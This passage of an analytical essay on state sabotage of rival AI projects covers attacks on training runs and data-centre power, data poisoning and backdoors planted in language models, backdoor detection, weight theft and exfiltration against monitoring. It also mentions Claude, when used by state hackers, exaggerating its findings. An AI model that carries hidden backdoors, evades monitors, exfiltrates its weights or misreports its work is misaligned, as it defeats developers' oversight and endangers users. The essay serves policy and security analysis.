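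An attacker can lose access, though, if the owner repairs a flaw, replaces equipment or finds the intruder, as happened to Volt Typhoon in some networks. AI data centres change especially fast because developers keep adding buildings and new generations of chips, so a state would have to renew its access repeatedly without getting caught. The agencies also described access to networks, not a completed attack, and it remains unknown how much damage Volt Typhoon could have done or how precisely it could have limited that damage.

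### How a training run recovers

Large training runs are often interrupted even without sabotage. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes in unusual detail a run on up to about 16,000 chips. The run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and 419 of these stops were unplanned, roughly one every three hours. Most of the unplanned stops came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Even so, the chips spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and engineers had to do substantial manual work only three times. If interruptions accounted for all the lost time, they averaged at most about 17 minutes each.

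Later systems recover faster. Google reported in 2025 that hardware failures interrupted the training of its Gemini 2.5 models several times an hour. When one group of chips failed, the others carried on at about 97% of normal speed, and the interruption lasted tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more. The Chinese company ByteDance reported in the same year that a three-month run on 9,600 chips spent 97% of its time on productive training. Developers built these systems to cope with accidents, but they also help against an attacker who only crashes machines. If each crash caused a 17-minute delay, an attacker would need about 2,500 crashes to set a project back by a month, and the engineers would surely start looking for an intruder long before then.

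Quiet corruption can cause a longer delay, because the engineers keep building on damaged work. Suppose an attacker starts corrupting a run just after the engineers save a checkpoint. Nobody notices for 20 days, and the engineers then need five days to find and repair the fault. They return to the checkpoint and repeat the lost training, so the project ends up 25 days behind. The table compares this with two other invented cases, and with a lead of six months, or about 180 days.

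| Attack | Delay | Attacks needed to use up a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| A crash costs one hour of training and three hours of repairs | 4 hours | 1,080 |
| Corruption goes unnoticed for 20 days, and diagnosis takes 5 | 25 days | About 7 |
| Corruption goes unnoticed through a 90-day run, and diagnosis takes 5 | 95 days | About 2 |

The 25-day delay would use up about 14% of the lead. If the leader were three weeks ahead, the same attack would put it behind, provided the follower lost no time. The effect of a cyberattack on an AI race therefore depends as much on how close the race is as on the attack. Delaney's estimate for MAIM, described earlier, requires China to delay American AI by at least six months. That would be hard to achieve with one attack on a training run, and even the worst case in the table falls well short of it.

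Spare hardware would shorten the delay. With 50% more chips and no loss of efficiency, the developer would redo the 20 days of training in a little over 13, cutting the total delay from 25 days to about 18. Meanwhile, researchers could continue with experiments, data preparation and work on older models. But an attack could be worse than the example if the engineers returned to a checkpoint that they wrongly thought was sound, or if the intruder remained in the system and struck again.

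Monitoring makes it harder for sabotage to go unnoticed for 20 days. Faulty chips sometimes produce wrong results without crashing, and Meta traced six of its interruptions to such errors. Google's system repeated any training step with suspicious measurements and compared the results to find the faulty machine. It repeated about 0.25% of the steps, and about 6% of those repeats revealed corruption. A human saboteur would be harder to catch than a random fault, because the saboteur could learn what the engineers look for and keep the corruption too slight for them to detect. But corruption that slight may also do little harm to the finished model. This is Maschmeyer's trade-off again, since the attacker has to give up intensity to stay hidden. A backdoor planted through poisoned training data might avoid this trade-off.

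Deleting the checkpoints would be more damaging than corrupting a run, since a developer without a sound copy would have to start again. But a developer can defend against this fairly easily by keeping copies on storage with no network connection. *Wired* reported that Maersk rebuilt its network after the NotPetya attack from an undamaged copy of vital records in Ghana, which survived by luck because a power cut had disconnected the office before the malware could reach it.

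Software that destroys chips could cause a much longer delay, because replacing them might take months. MIRI doubts that such an attack could disable most of a large project. The project's hardware may be of different makes and run by different organisations, so a weapon designed for one type would not work on all of it. Operators who noticed the damage could also switch off the power before it spread, and later resume work with the surviving chips. Chips are still a more promising target than centrifuges in that few AI developers can make advanced chips, whereas Iran could make its own replacement centrifuges.

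If an attack visibly stops training and a warning arrives, the rival's government knows that someone can reach its project and can decide whether to back down. Quietly corrupting the training run may gain more time, but the victim may blame its own engineers and carry on. The sabotage then delays the project without deterring anyone, at least until the victim discovers the cause. An attacker who wants to compel a shutdown would sooner or later have to reveal itself or make the sabotage obvious, which would help the victim find and close the way in.

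### Power, cooling and the neighbours

Hendrycks suggested cutting off the electricity, which looks simpler than interfering with the software. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), examines the related problem of whether American authorities could cut the power to stop an AI system that had escaped human control. Colgan and colleagues report that on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection, and they call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop".

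Much of the paper concerns American law, which would not constrain a foreign saboteur, but the backup power would still help against one. An attacker would have to disable it along with the main supply, or keep the main supply off until the fuel ran out. Outages caused by past attacks on power grids have not lasted that long, and would barely affect a data centre with working generators. In December 2015, hackers cut off about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, but staff restored power within hours by operating switches by hand. A second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

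A developer might not buy enough backup generators for a whole training hall, however, because a training run can restart from a checkpoint when the power returns. Even then, a blackout of a few hours would delay the run only by those hours and the time needed to restart. A delay of months would require lasting damage to equipment that is slow to replace, such as large transformers. Colgan and colleagues also observe that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a system can run at sites that are smaller, more numerous and harder to see. The owner of a finished model could therefore move it elsewhere. An intelligence recursion would be harder to move if it used hundreds of thousands of chips at once.

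An attack on the cooling might interrupt a project even if generators kept the power on. Chips that get too hot slow down and then switch off, which protects them from most damage but stops the work. But the attack would usually affect everything else in the building too, and many data centres serve more than one customer. In October 2023, a cooling fault during planned maintenance at a data centre in Singapore disrupted two banks, DBS and Citibank. The government later told parliament that about 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions had failed.

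Attacks on the power supply can spread even further. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused data centres using about 1,500 megawatts to switch to backup power almost simultaneously. Grid operators had to deal with the sudden surplus of electricity, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. Nobody lost power, but the incident shows how much large data centres and the public grid can affect each other. A power plant that supplies only an AI site would therefore be a safer target than a substation that also serves a city.

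Whether an attack can spare civilians thus depends largely on the site and on how deep the attacker's access goes. At a campus built only for training, an attacker could shut everything down and harm few outsiders. In a shared cloud data centre, the attacker would have to disrupt one customer's training jobs without affecting other customers. That requires detailed knowledge of the software that runs those jobs, which takes time to gather and may be out of date by the time of the attack. Cutting the power or cooling requires less knowledge of the AI project but harms more bystanders. The MAIM proposal to build data centres away from cities would reduce the danger to nearby residents, but it would not protect a distant hospital that keeps its records in one of them.

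### What AI changes for attack and defence

AI could weaken the trade-off by doing the slow work of studying a target and finding its flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute measures AI agents' progress by having them attempt complete attacks on simulated computer networks, called "ranges". Its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. With the same computing budget, GPT-4o (2024) completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. A larger budget improved the results further. In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

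Another of the institute's ranges imitates an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs power and cooling equipment. The best models in the March paper completed fewer than two of its seven steps on average. By May, the institute reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had also finished this range in some attempts. The results show that AI can carry out long attacks on targets that are easier than a leading AI company. Unlike a covert saboteur, the agents faced no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

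Evidence from real attacks is consistent with AI making hacking faster but less reliable. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers whom it judged to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. The model did 80 to 90% of the work, at a pace no human team could match, and the hackers got into a few of the targets. But the model's output sometimes exaggerated its findings or included login details that did not work. Such mistakes are tolerable in espionage because the hackers can try elsewhere, but a sabotage agent that misidentified the machines it controlled could shut down a hospital's systems along with a training run, or reveal the operation before it had any effect.

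Defenders can use the same abilities. Mozilla said in April 2026 that one new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Repairs on this scale threaten prepared attacks, which rely on secret flaws. A state that had spent years gaining access to a data centre might lose it in an afternoon. Defenders benefit more slowly where repairs are hard to install, as with industrial equipment that has to keep running. Power and cooling systems may therefore stay vulnerable for longer than the software that manages training.

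It is hard to say whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, but MAIM has a particular difficulty because the project that most needs stopping has the most capable AI. Its owner can use models that nobody else has to search its own systems for flaws and intruders, and those models would keep improving during an intelligence recursion. An attacker needs only one way in, so better defence would not make the project safe from every attack. Still, a state that relied on hacking would probably have its best chance early, before the recursion had produced much, when it would also have the least evidence that an attack was necessary.

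## Contaminating a rival's training data

Unlike tampering with a training run in progress, data poisoning does not require access to a rival's computers. Developers collect much of their training text from the open web, so a state could publish poisoned material there and wait for a rival to download it. The state might want to lower the model's general ability, or to plant a backdoor that leaves ordinary performance unchanged until a specific trigger appears in the input. It might also just want the rival's government to distrust the model, which could happen even if nobody had poisoned the data.

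Evidence that an attacker can achieve one of these aims does not show that they can achieve the others. Someone who plants a backdoor tries to preserve the model's other abilities, because a visible drop in performance would prompt an investigation. A successful backdoor experiment therefore usually shows that general ability survived. Distrust depends on what officials believe about a model, and they may be wrong about whether it has been poisoned.

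### How many documents a backdoor takes

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Their models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained some models of each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained each combination three times.

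The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. The team had the models continue 300 ordinary excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably damaged text. By the end of training, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

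The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. The table compares that assumption with one of a fixed number of documents, using the study's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document. The last row is a hypothetical larger dataset.

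| Training data | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Documents needed if the number is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | About 7,000 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens | About 155,000 | 250 |
| 10 trillion tokens | About 6 million | 250, if the pattern continues |

A larger dataset makes a developer safer if the attacker must poison a fixed share of it, because the clean text dilutes the poison. If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, a larger dataset gives no such protection and offers more places to plant them.

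The pattern also held for a different backdoor, which made an existing model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. It held again when the team poisoned the smaller datasets that developers use to fine-tune finished models. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo switch language more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

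The leading models are much larger than any of these, and the pattern may not hold for them. Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach. In its summary of the study, Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to create backdoors that insert flaws into code or bypass a model's safety training.

The results also do not show that a few hundred documents can lower a model's general ability. Researchers call the gibberish backdoor a "denial-of-service" attack, but the model produces gibberish only when the trigger appears. Souly and colleagues gave eight standard tests to one poisoned version of the 6.9-billion-weight model, and its scores stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's. To weaken a model across all subjects, the poison would have to outweigh the good text on each of them. That would probably take a substantial share of the training data, although the experiments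 did not test this.

Needing only a small, fixed number of documents to contaminate a model matters less to a state than to a lone hacker, because a state could easily produce millions. Anthropic argues that an attacker's main problem has always been getting chosen material into the dataset, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make the page longer. For a state, the advantage of needing few documents is that they are less likely to attract attention.

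Getting poisoned documents into a training set may not be very difficult. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used public training dataset. A leading developer's private collection could be harder to reach, and outsiders generally do not know what it contains.

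### Whether a backdoor survives later training

The later training that turns a model into an assistant or agent might erase a backdoor, and early results were mixed. In experiments by Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024), backdoors that made a model produce gibberish survived in models of up to 7 billion weights, but those that made it comply with harmful requests mostly did not. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors in their "sleeper agent" models could survive safety training, especially in larger models. But they had inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning, not by poisoning the original training data.

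Souly and colleagues tested only a simplified version of later training, in which they taught models poisoned with the language-switching backdoor to answer German questions in English. The backdoor almost stopped working in the 6.9-billion-weight model, and 100 such examples cut its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. The test favoured the defender because the researchers knew that the hidden behaviour involved German. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does cannot train against it so directly.

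Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out commands on a computer. This later training included fine-tuning on examples, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program the attacker controlled.

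The team tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was a file path containing a company's name, which might appear on the company's own machines without the attacker's help. After all the later training, the file path set off the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts in the largest model and 13.1% in the smallest. For the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 2.1%. The rate for a single attempt would be lower, though an agent in daily use could encounter a trigger many times.

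Later training barely affected the stronger version of this backdoor. In the largest model, the success rate with the file path was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on general tests, averaging 58.5% compared with 58.3% at the largest size.

However, the backdoor's success depended heavily on the amount of poison. In one series of runs with the rare string, the success rate fell from 20.0% at a 0.1% share (roughly 500,000 documents) to 1.4% with 2,500 documents. The earlier study reliably produced gibberish with a tenth as many documents, but this backdoor was more harmful and the experiments differed in other ways too. Because Hu and colleagues kept the size of the dataset fixed, their results cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share mattered. Their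 paper also cites the 2025 study as evidence that backdoors survive later training, which that study did not claim.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite result for a backdoor that researchers planted during fine-tuning. Clean preference training deactivated it in models with up to 8 billion weights. One likely reason for the difference is that this backdoor made models comply with harmful requests, which the preference training taught them to refuse. Hu and colleagues also used preference data about harmful requests, but their backdoor ran a command, which that data did not cover. A developer may therefore remove some backdoors by accident and leave others untouched.

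### Finding and removing backdoors

IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, spent several years on TrojAI, a programme that looked for backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. Weight analysis searches a model's weights for statistical oddities. It is fast but works poorly on large models, where the traces of a backdoor become too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off hidden behaviour. It did better as models grew, but it takes a lot of computing. Large language models remain the hardest case because they accept so many inputs, and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

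Newer tools are good at detecting simpler backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that one scanner identified 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, and the largest models tested had only 14 billion weights. The scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, which *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also describes as hard to detect.

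An investigator may be able to narrow the search for a backdoor's trigger without finding the exact phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose backdoor responded to a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method ranked phrases about deployment highest among the suspected triggers, although none of them set off the backdoor.

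Other researchers study what happens inside a model when a trigger appears. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a harmless backdoor made models with 1 and 8 billion weights continue English text in French or German. The researchers could tell triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly by the models' internal activity, and they suppressed the behaviour by disabling some of the features involved. They knew the trigger in advance, which a real defender would not. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports tests in which simple detectors, without any examples of the trigger, recognised that a model was about to misbehave. Such detectors could protect a model in use even if nobody had found its backdoor.

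Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor, but proving that it is gone is much harder. Specialised training has weakened backdoors in experiments where the defenders did not know the trigger. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal unsolved, because trying to remove a backdoor can damage the model and defenders cannot be certain that nothing remains. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting what AI agents can do, for example by running them in isolation, limiting their permissions and asking a person to confirm risky commands. These controls can limit the harm from an undetected backdoor.

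### Poisoning as a deterrent

Strategists have only begun to consider how data poisoning would affect rivalry between states. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models how states build up their own AI and degrade each other's. It includes datasets among the resources a rival could attack, but leaves poisoning to future work.

The main weakness of data contamination as a deterrent is that the poison has to be in the data before the model trains on it, perhaps long before anyone could detect an intelligence recursion. A state that waited for its rival to cross the red line would be too late. But if it poisoned the data in advance to lower the model's general ability, it would harm a rival that respected the red line as much as one that crossed it, so the rival would have no reason to comply.

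A backdoor can be more selective, because it does nothing until the trigger appears. But to use it in response to a crossed red line, the attacker has to get the trigger in front of the model at the right time. That might be difficult if the model is doing AI research inside a closed laboratory and reads little that outsiders can influence. A trigger that occurs naturally in the rival's own files avoids this problem, but then the attacker cannot choose when the backdoor activates, or stop it from activating if the rival backs down.

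The attacker would also have trouble finding out whether the poisoning had worked. It would not know which documents the rival had downloaded, how many had passed the filters, or what later training had done to the backdoor. If the rival sold access to the model, the attacker could pose as a customer and try the trigger, at the risk of leaving the trigger in the rival's records, but it could not test a model kept for internal research. Suppose the attack succeeds only if enough documents enter the data, the model learns the backdoor, the backdoor survives, and the trigger reaches the model. If each step has a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all four succeed is about 24%. In the model of deterrence set out earlier, a threat to the project alone had to be more than 90% likely to succeed to deter the rival.

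Developers can also make poisoning harder by filtering their training data, but this has limits against a state. If 250 poisoned documents must reach the model, a filter that removes 99% of them forces the attacker to plant 25,000, which a government could manage. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would have to catch almost all the poison, and they point out that poison written as ordinary prose is hard to detect.

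Some developers replace part of their web text with synthetic data, which is text written by another model. This keeps poisoned web pages out of that part of the data, but a backdoored model might pass on its hidden behaviour through what it writes. Reinforcement learning also needs less outside text, because the model learns from its own attempts, but it did not remove the backdoor in the experiment on agents. An intelligence recursion would probably rely on both methods. Poisoning the web might therefore matter less for new models as AI research became more automated, although contamination inherited from earlier models or old datasets could remain.

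Poisoned documents on the open web could also harm countries that have nothing to do with the dispute. Many developers collect the same pages, and if a fixed number of documents is enough to plant a backdoor, models trained on small and large datasets alike would be affected. The attacker could remove the poisoned documents from its government's data, but it could hardly warn all its universities, companies and allies without revealing the operation. A trigger that occurs only at the intended target would limit the damage, although the other models would still contain the backdoor.

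An insider could confine the poisoned data to one developer. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but researchers have studied less closely whether this is feasible. The state would also need access to people in the rival's supply chain, whereas anyone can post poisoned data on the web.

### Claiming to have planted a backdoor

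Delaney mentions an easier option in a list of arguments he does not necessarily endorse. China could claim to have put backdoors in American models, whether or not it had. If the United States could then no longer trust its models for sensitive work, it would find it harder to turn a lead in AI into military dominance.

The claim would not have to be very convincing to affect the most dangerous uses. Suppose using a model in some role brings a benefit B if the model is sound and causes a loss D if it has a backdoor. On average, the owner does better without the model when the probability of a backdoor exceeds B/(B + D). If the loss would be 99 times the benefit, as it might be in nuclear command, a probability above 1% would rule the model out. If the loss equals the benefit, the probability has to exceed 50%. The same claim could therefore keep a model out of weapons systems but have little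 effect on its use in isolated research.

Inspection could reduce the owner's doubt without removing it. Suppose officials give the claim a 20% chance of being true and use a scanner that misses 12% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm. If the scanner finds nothing, the probability falls to about 3%. That may be low enough for managing supplies, but it is three times too high for the nuclear example. The 12% is roughly the miss rate of the scanner described earlier, which was tested on simple backdoors in small models. If the scanner missed half of all backdoors, a clean result would lower the probability only to about 11%.

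Officials would have more reason to believe a claim that their training data had been contaminated if they had found foreign agents among their data suppliers, or if the claimant had revealed details of the dataset that outsiders should not know. An announcement alone would be weak evidence, because a state that wanted to slow its rival could make one whether or not it was true. A state with a real backdoor might prefer to keep it secret to preserve its value for spying or war.

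The claimant could provide better evidence by revealing a working trigger. The owner could then test the trigger and search the training data for the documents that taught the model to respond to it. If the owner found those documents, it could remove them and look for similar ones. The claimant would therefore give up one backdoor, but its claim to have planted others would be much more believable.

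Even a successful demonstration might not show whether a backdoor was planted. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" trojans, weaknesses that nobody planted but that an attacker can exploit in the same way. A state might find one in a publicly available model and claim to have planted it, or the owner might dismiss a real backdoor as an ordinary flaw. Finding the poisoned documents would show that the backdoor was planted, but failing to find them would not rule this out.

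If officials believed the claim, they could still let the project continue while supervising the model closely and keeping it away from weapons. Training a replacement on carefully checked data would restore more confidence but might take months. In a close race, that delay could erase the leader's advantage, even if the original model had been sound.

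## Stealing a rival's model weights

Stealing the leader's model weights closes the gap between rivals by moving the follower forward, whereas most sabotage does so by holding the leader back. Because the theft doesn't harm the leader's own project, the leader may not know that it has lost its lead.

### Theft as a deterrent and as a substitute for one

Adam Khoja, in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, called theft of weights "arguably a type of maiming attack" because it reduces the gap in capabilities between states. A government may race to superintelligence partly to be the only one that has it. If it expects a rival to have a stolen copy within weeks, it has less reason to race.

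How much the threat of theft deters a project's owner depends on what the model is worth once a rival has it too. Suppose the finished project is worth 1 to its owner, 0.6 from having a monopoly and 0.4 from using the model, and the owner must spend another 0.1 to finish it. Even if theft is certain, the owner will carry on, because it spends 0.1 to gain 0.4. But suppose the owner could secure the monopoly by spending an extra 0.2 on a crash programme, and would lose that 0.2 if the rival stole the model. The crash programme would be worthwhile only if the chance of theft were below two-thirds. The threat of theft can therefore discourage the owner from seeking a monopoly but not from building the model.

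Theft might also make deterrence unnecessary. Delaney suggests that China may not attack American projects if it is confident it can stay close behind them. It could have that confidence if it were still able to steal weights deep into an intelligence recursion, because the United States would then not gain a large lead.

However, theft relieves only a rival's fear of being dominated. It does not reduce the risk of humans losing control of the system, and it increases that risk if the thief runs its copy less carefully than the owner does. Theft could also speed up the race, because it would close the gap between leader and follower and give both a reason to hurry. A government that expects to steal the next model also has less reason to negotiate limits on building it.

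A stolen copy would also make later sabotage easier. An attacker that had poisoned the rival's training data could privately test the triggers it had planted on the copy as often as it liked, and search for other weaknesses that the original shares.

### What a thief needs besides the weights

Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Those figures are now old, but they show why weights are attractive to steal. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it is small enough for an engineer to remember, and a thief might work it out from the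 structure of the weights.

An AI agent that does research or hacking also depends on software around the model, which gives it tools, breaks up long tasks and checks its work. A capable state could write its own version, though it might take a while to match the original's performance. The state would also have to consider whether the owner had planted a backdoor in the weights as a trap.

Building the next model requires knowledge that the weights mostly do not contain. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) distinguish weights, which a thief can use immediately, from the methods for building better models, which remain useful over several generations. They report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, or cut it to roughly a third each year.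 Suppose a thief has one fifth of the victim's chips and does not improve its methods for a year, while the victim's improve at that rate. The thief would be at a fifteenfold disadvantage in training, because the fivefold gap in chips multiplies the threefold gap in methods. A real thief would improve its methods too, so this is an extreme case.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that stolen training methods, too, are valuable only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to carry them out, although a state without these could pass the methods to one that had them. Some methods stay valuable for years, while others give an advantage for only weeks before rivals discover them independently.

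### How a shortage of chips reopens the gap

Even with a perfect copy of the weights, the follower may soon fall behind. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might leave it uncompetitive even with the same models as the United States. If the victim runs 100,000 copies of a model as AI researchers, a thief with one fifth of the chips can run only 20,000.

Suppose that the victim runs five times as many copies of the model as the thief, that research advances in proportion to the number of copies, and that the two sides are level on the day of the theft. After five months, the thief has done only as much work as the victim did in one. It is four months behind at the victim's pace, and would need another 20 months at its own pace to reach the victim's current position.

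The proportional assumption probably understates the thief's speed, because extra researchers duplicate one another's work. If progress rises with the square root of the number of copies, the thief works at about 45% of the victim's speed. The thief may also devote more of its chips to research. If the victim uses 60% of its chips to serve customers and the thief uses none, the thief has half as many research copies as the victim rather than a fifth. The table shows how soon the gap would reopen in each case, with progress measured in months of the victim's work.

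| Assumption | Thief's speed compared with the victim's | Time until one month behind | Time until three months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in proportion to copies | 20% | 1.3 months | 3.8 months |
| Progress with the square root of copies | 45% | 1.8 months | 5.4 months |
| Progress in proportion, but the victim serves customers with 60% of its chips | 50% | 2 months | 6 months |

To stay within a month of the victim, the thief would have to steal a new model every one to two months. These figures are optimistic for the thief, because they leave out the time needed to copy the weights and set them up, and are based on the victim moving at a constant speed. In an intelligence recursion, the victim would probably speed up, because each better model would also be a better researcher.

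A follower may not need to keep up with the leader, though. If it mainly wants to know what weapons or cyberattacks the leader's system could devise, running a few thousand copies of it might reveal enough to prepare a defence. Theft is more useful for this than for winning a race.

### Five levels of security

RAND researchers interviewed more than 30 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights or assist a theft, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They then defined five security levels by the kinds of attackers each should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

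| Level | Attackers the system should usually withstand | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, limits on who can reach sensitive data |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | A programme against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
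| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights cut off from all outside networks except in production use, eight independent layers |

For MAIM, the gap between SL4 and SL5 matters most. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. A state that feared for its independence would surely give a rival's superintelligence project top priority. In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the measures for SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best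 state hackers.

Leading developers rarely say where they stand on this scale. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger protection for Claude Opus 4, with more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Its policy at the time expressly excluded state-sponsored programmes that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic was therefore claiming something like SL3. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended security in line with SL4 for a future model able to automate AI research fully, but this does not show how well the company protected its current models.

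Outside assessments from 2025 and 2026 also point to the lower half of the scale. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, put its fictional leading American company at SL2 in early 2026 and working towards SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers might already take the measures needed at the lower levels. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, although she expected developers to phase this out. A company that allows this does not fully meet SL2.

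*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence about the upper levels. The experts consulted for it ranked confidential computing, which keeps data protected inside the chip while a program uses it, fourth among the most important areas for further work. They ranked tamper-proof hardware for weights eighth. RAND's SL4 calls for confidential computing, so developers had probably not generally reached that level. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security, which gives them an interest in finding current security inadequate. The first revision of a proposed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also appeared only in 2026.

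None of this is an audit, and a company might prefer not to reveal how good its security is. But a determined state could probably still steal weights from at least some leading developers. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney thought China "very likely could".

### Getting two terabytes out of the building

The size of a large model's files gives it some natural protection against theft. RAND estimated that the leading models of 2024 took up terabytes. A thief with access to two terabytes of weights would need about 4.4 hours to send them out over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the owner limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, the same transfer would take about 23 days.

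The slower transfer gives the owner more time to notice. If the security team has a 10% chance each day of spotting the leak, the thief has about a 98% chance of finishing the fast transfer undetected, but only about a 9% chance with the slow one. Compressing the weights to half their size would cut the 23 days to under 12 and raise the thief's chance to about 30%, though compression usually makes the model perform somewhat worse.

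RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. How well a limit works depends partly on how much data the model normally sends out. A popular public model that produced a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, would send out four terabytes a day in answers alone. A limit loose enough to allow that would also let the weights out in half a day, if the thief could use the whole connection. A model that does research inside one company needs to send out much less data, so its owner could set a far tighter limit.

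Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights, because the files are so large. These limits don't stop an insider with a portable drive, which can hold two terabytes. RAND's SL5 therefore adds rules that would stop even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room.

### Known thefts

There is little public evidence of stolen weights. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In the other case, the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed in 2024 that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a model. Both developers had shared the weights with outsiders, so neither case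 shows that a state can break into a closely guarded data centre.

Thieves have also taken trade secrets. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while working with companies in China. According to the *New York Times*, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum in 2023 and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

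No government or leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. The lack of confirmation is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to hide it. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed also said that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

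### Distillation

The best-documented accusations against Chinese companies concern distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The distiller sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers, without accessing the stronger model's weights. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

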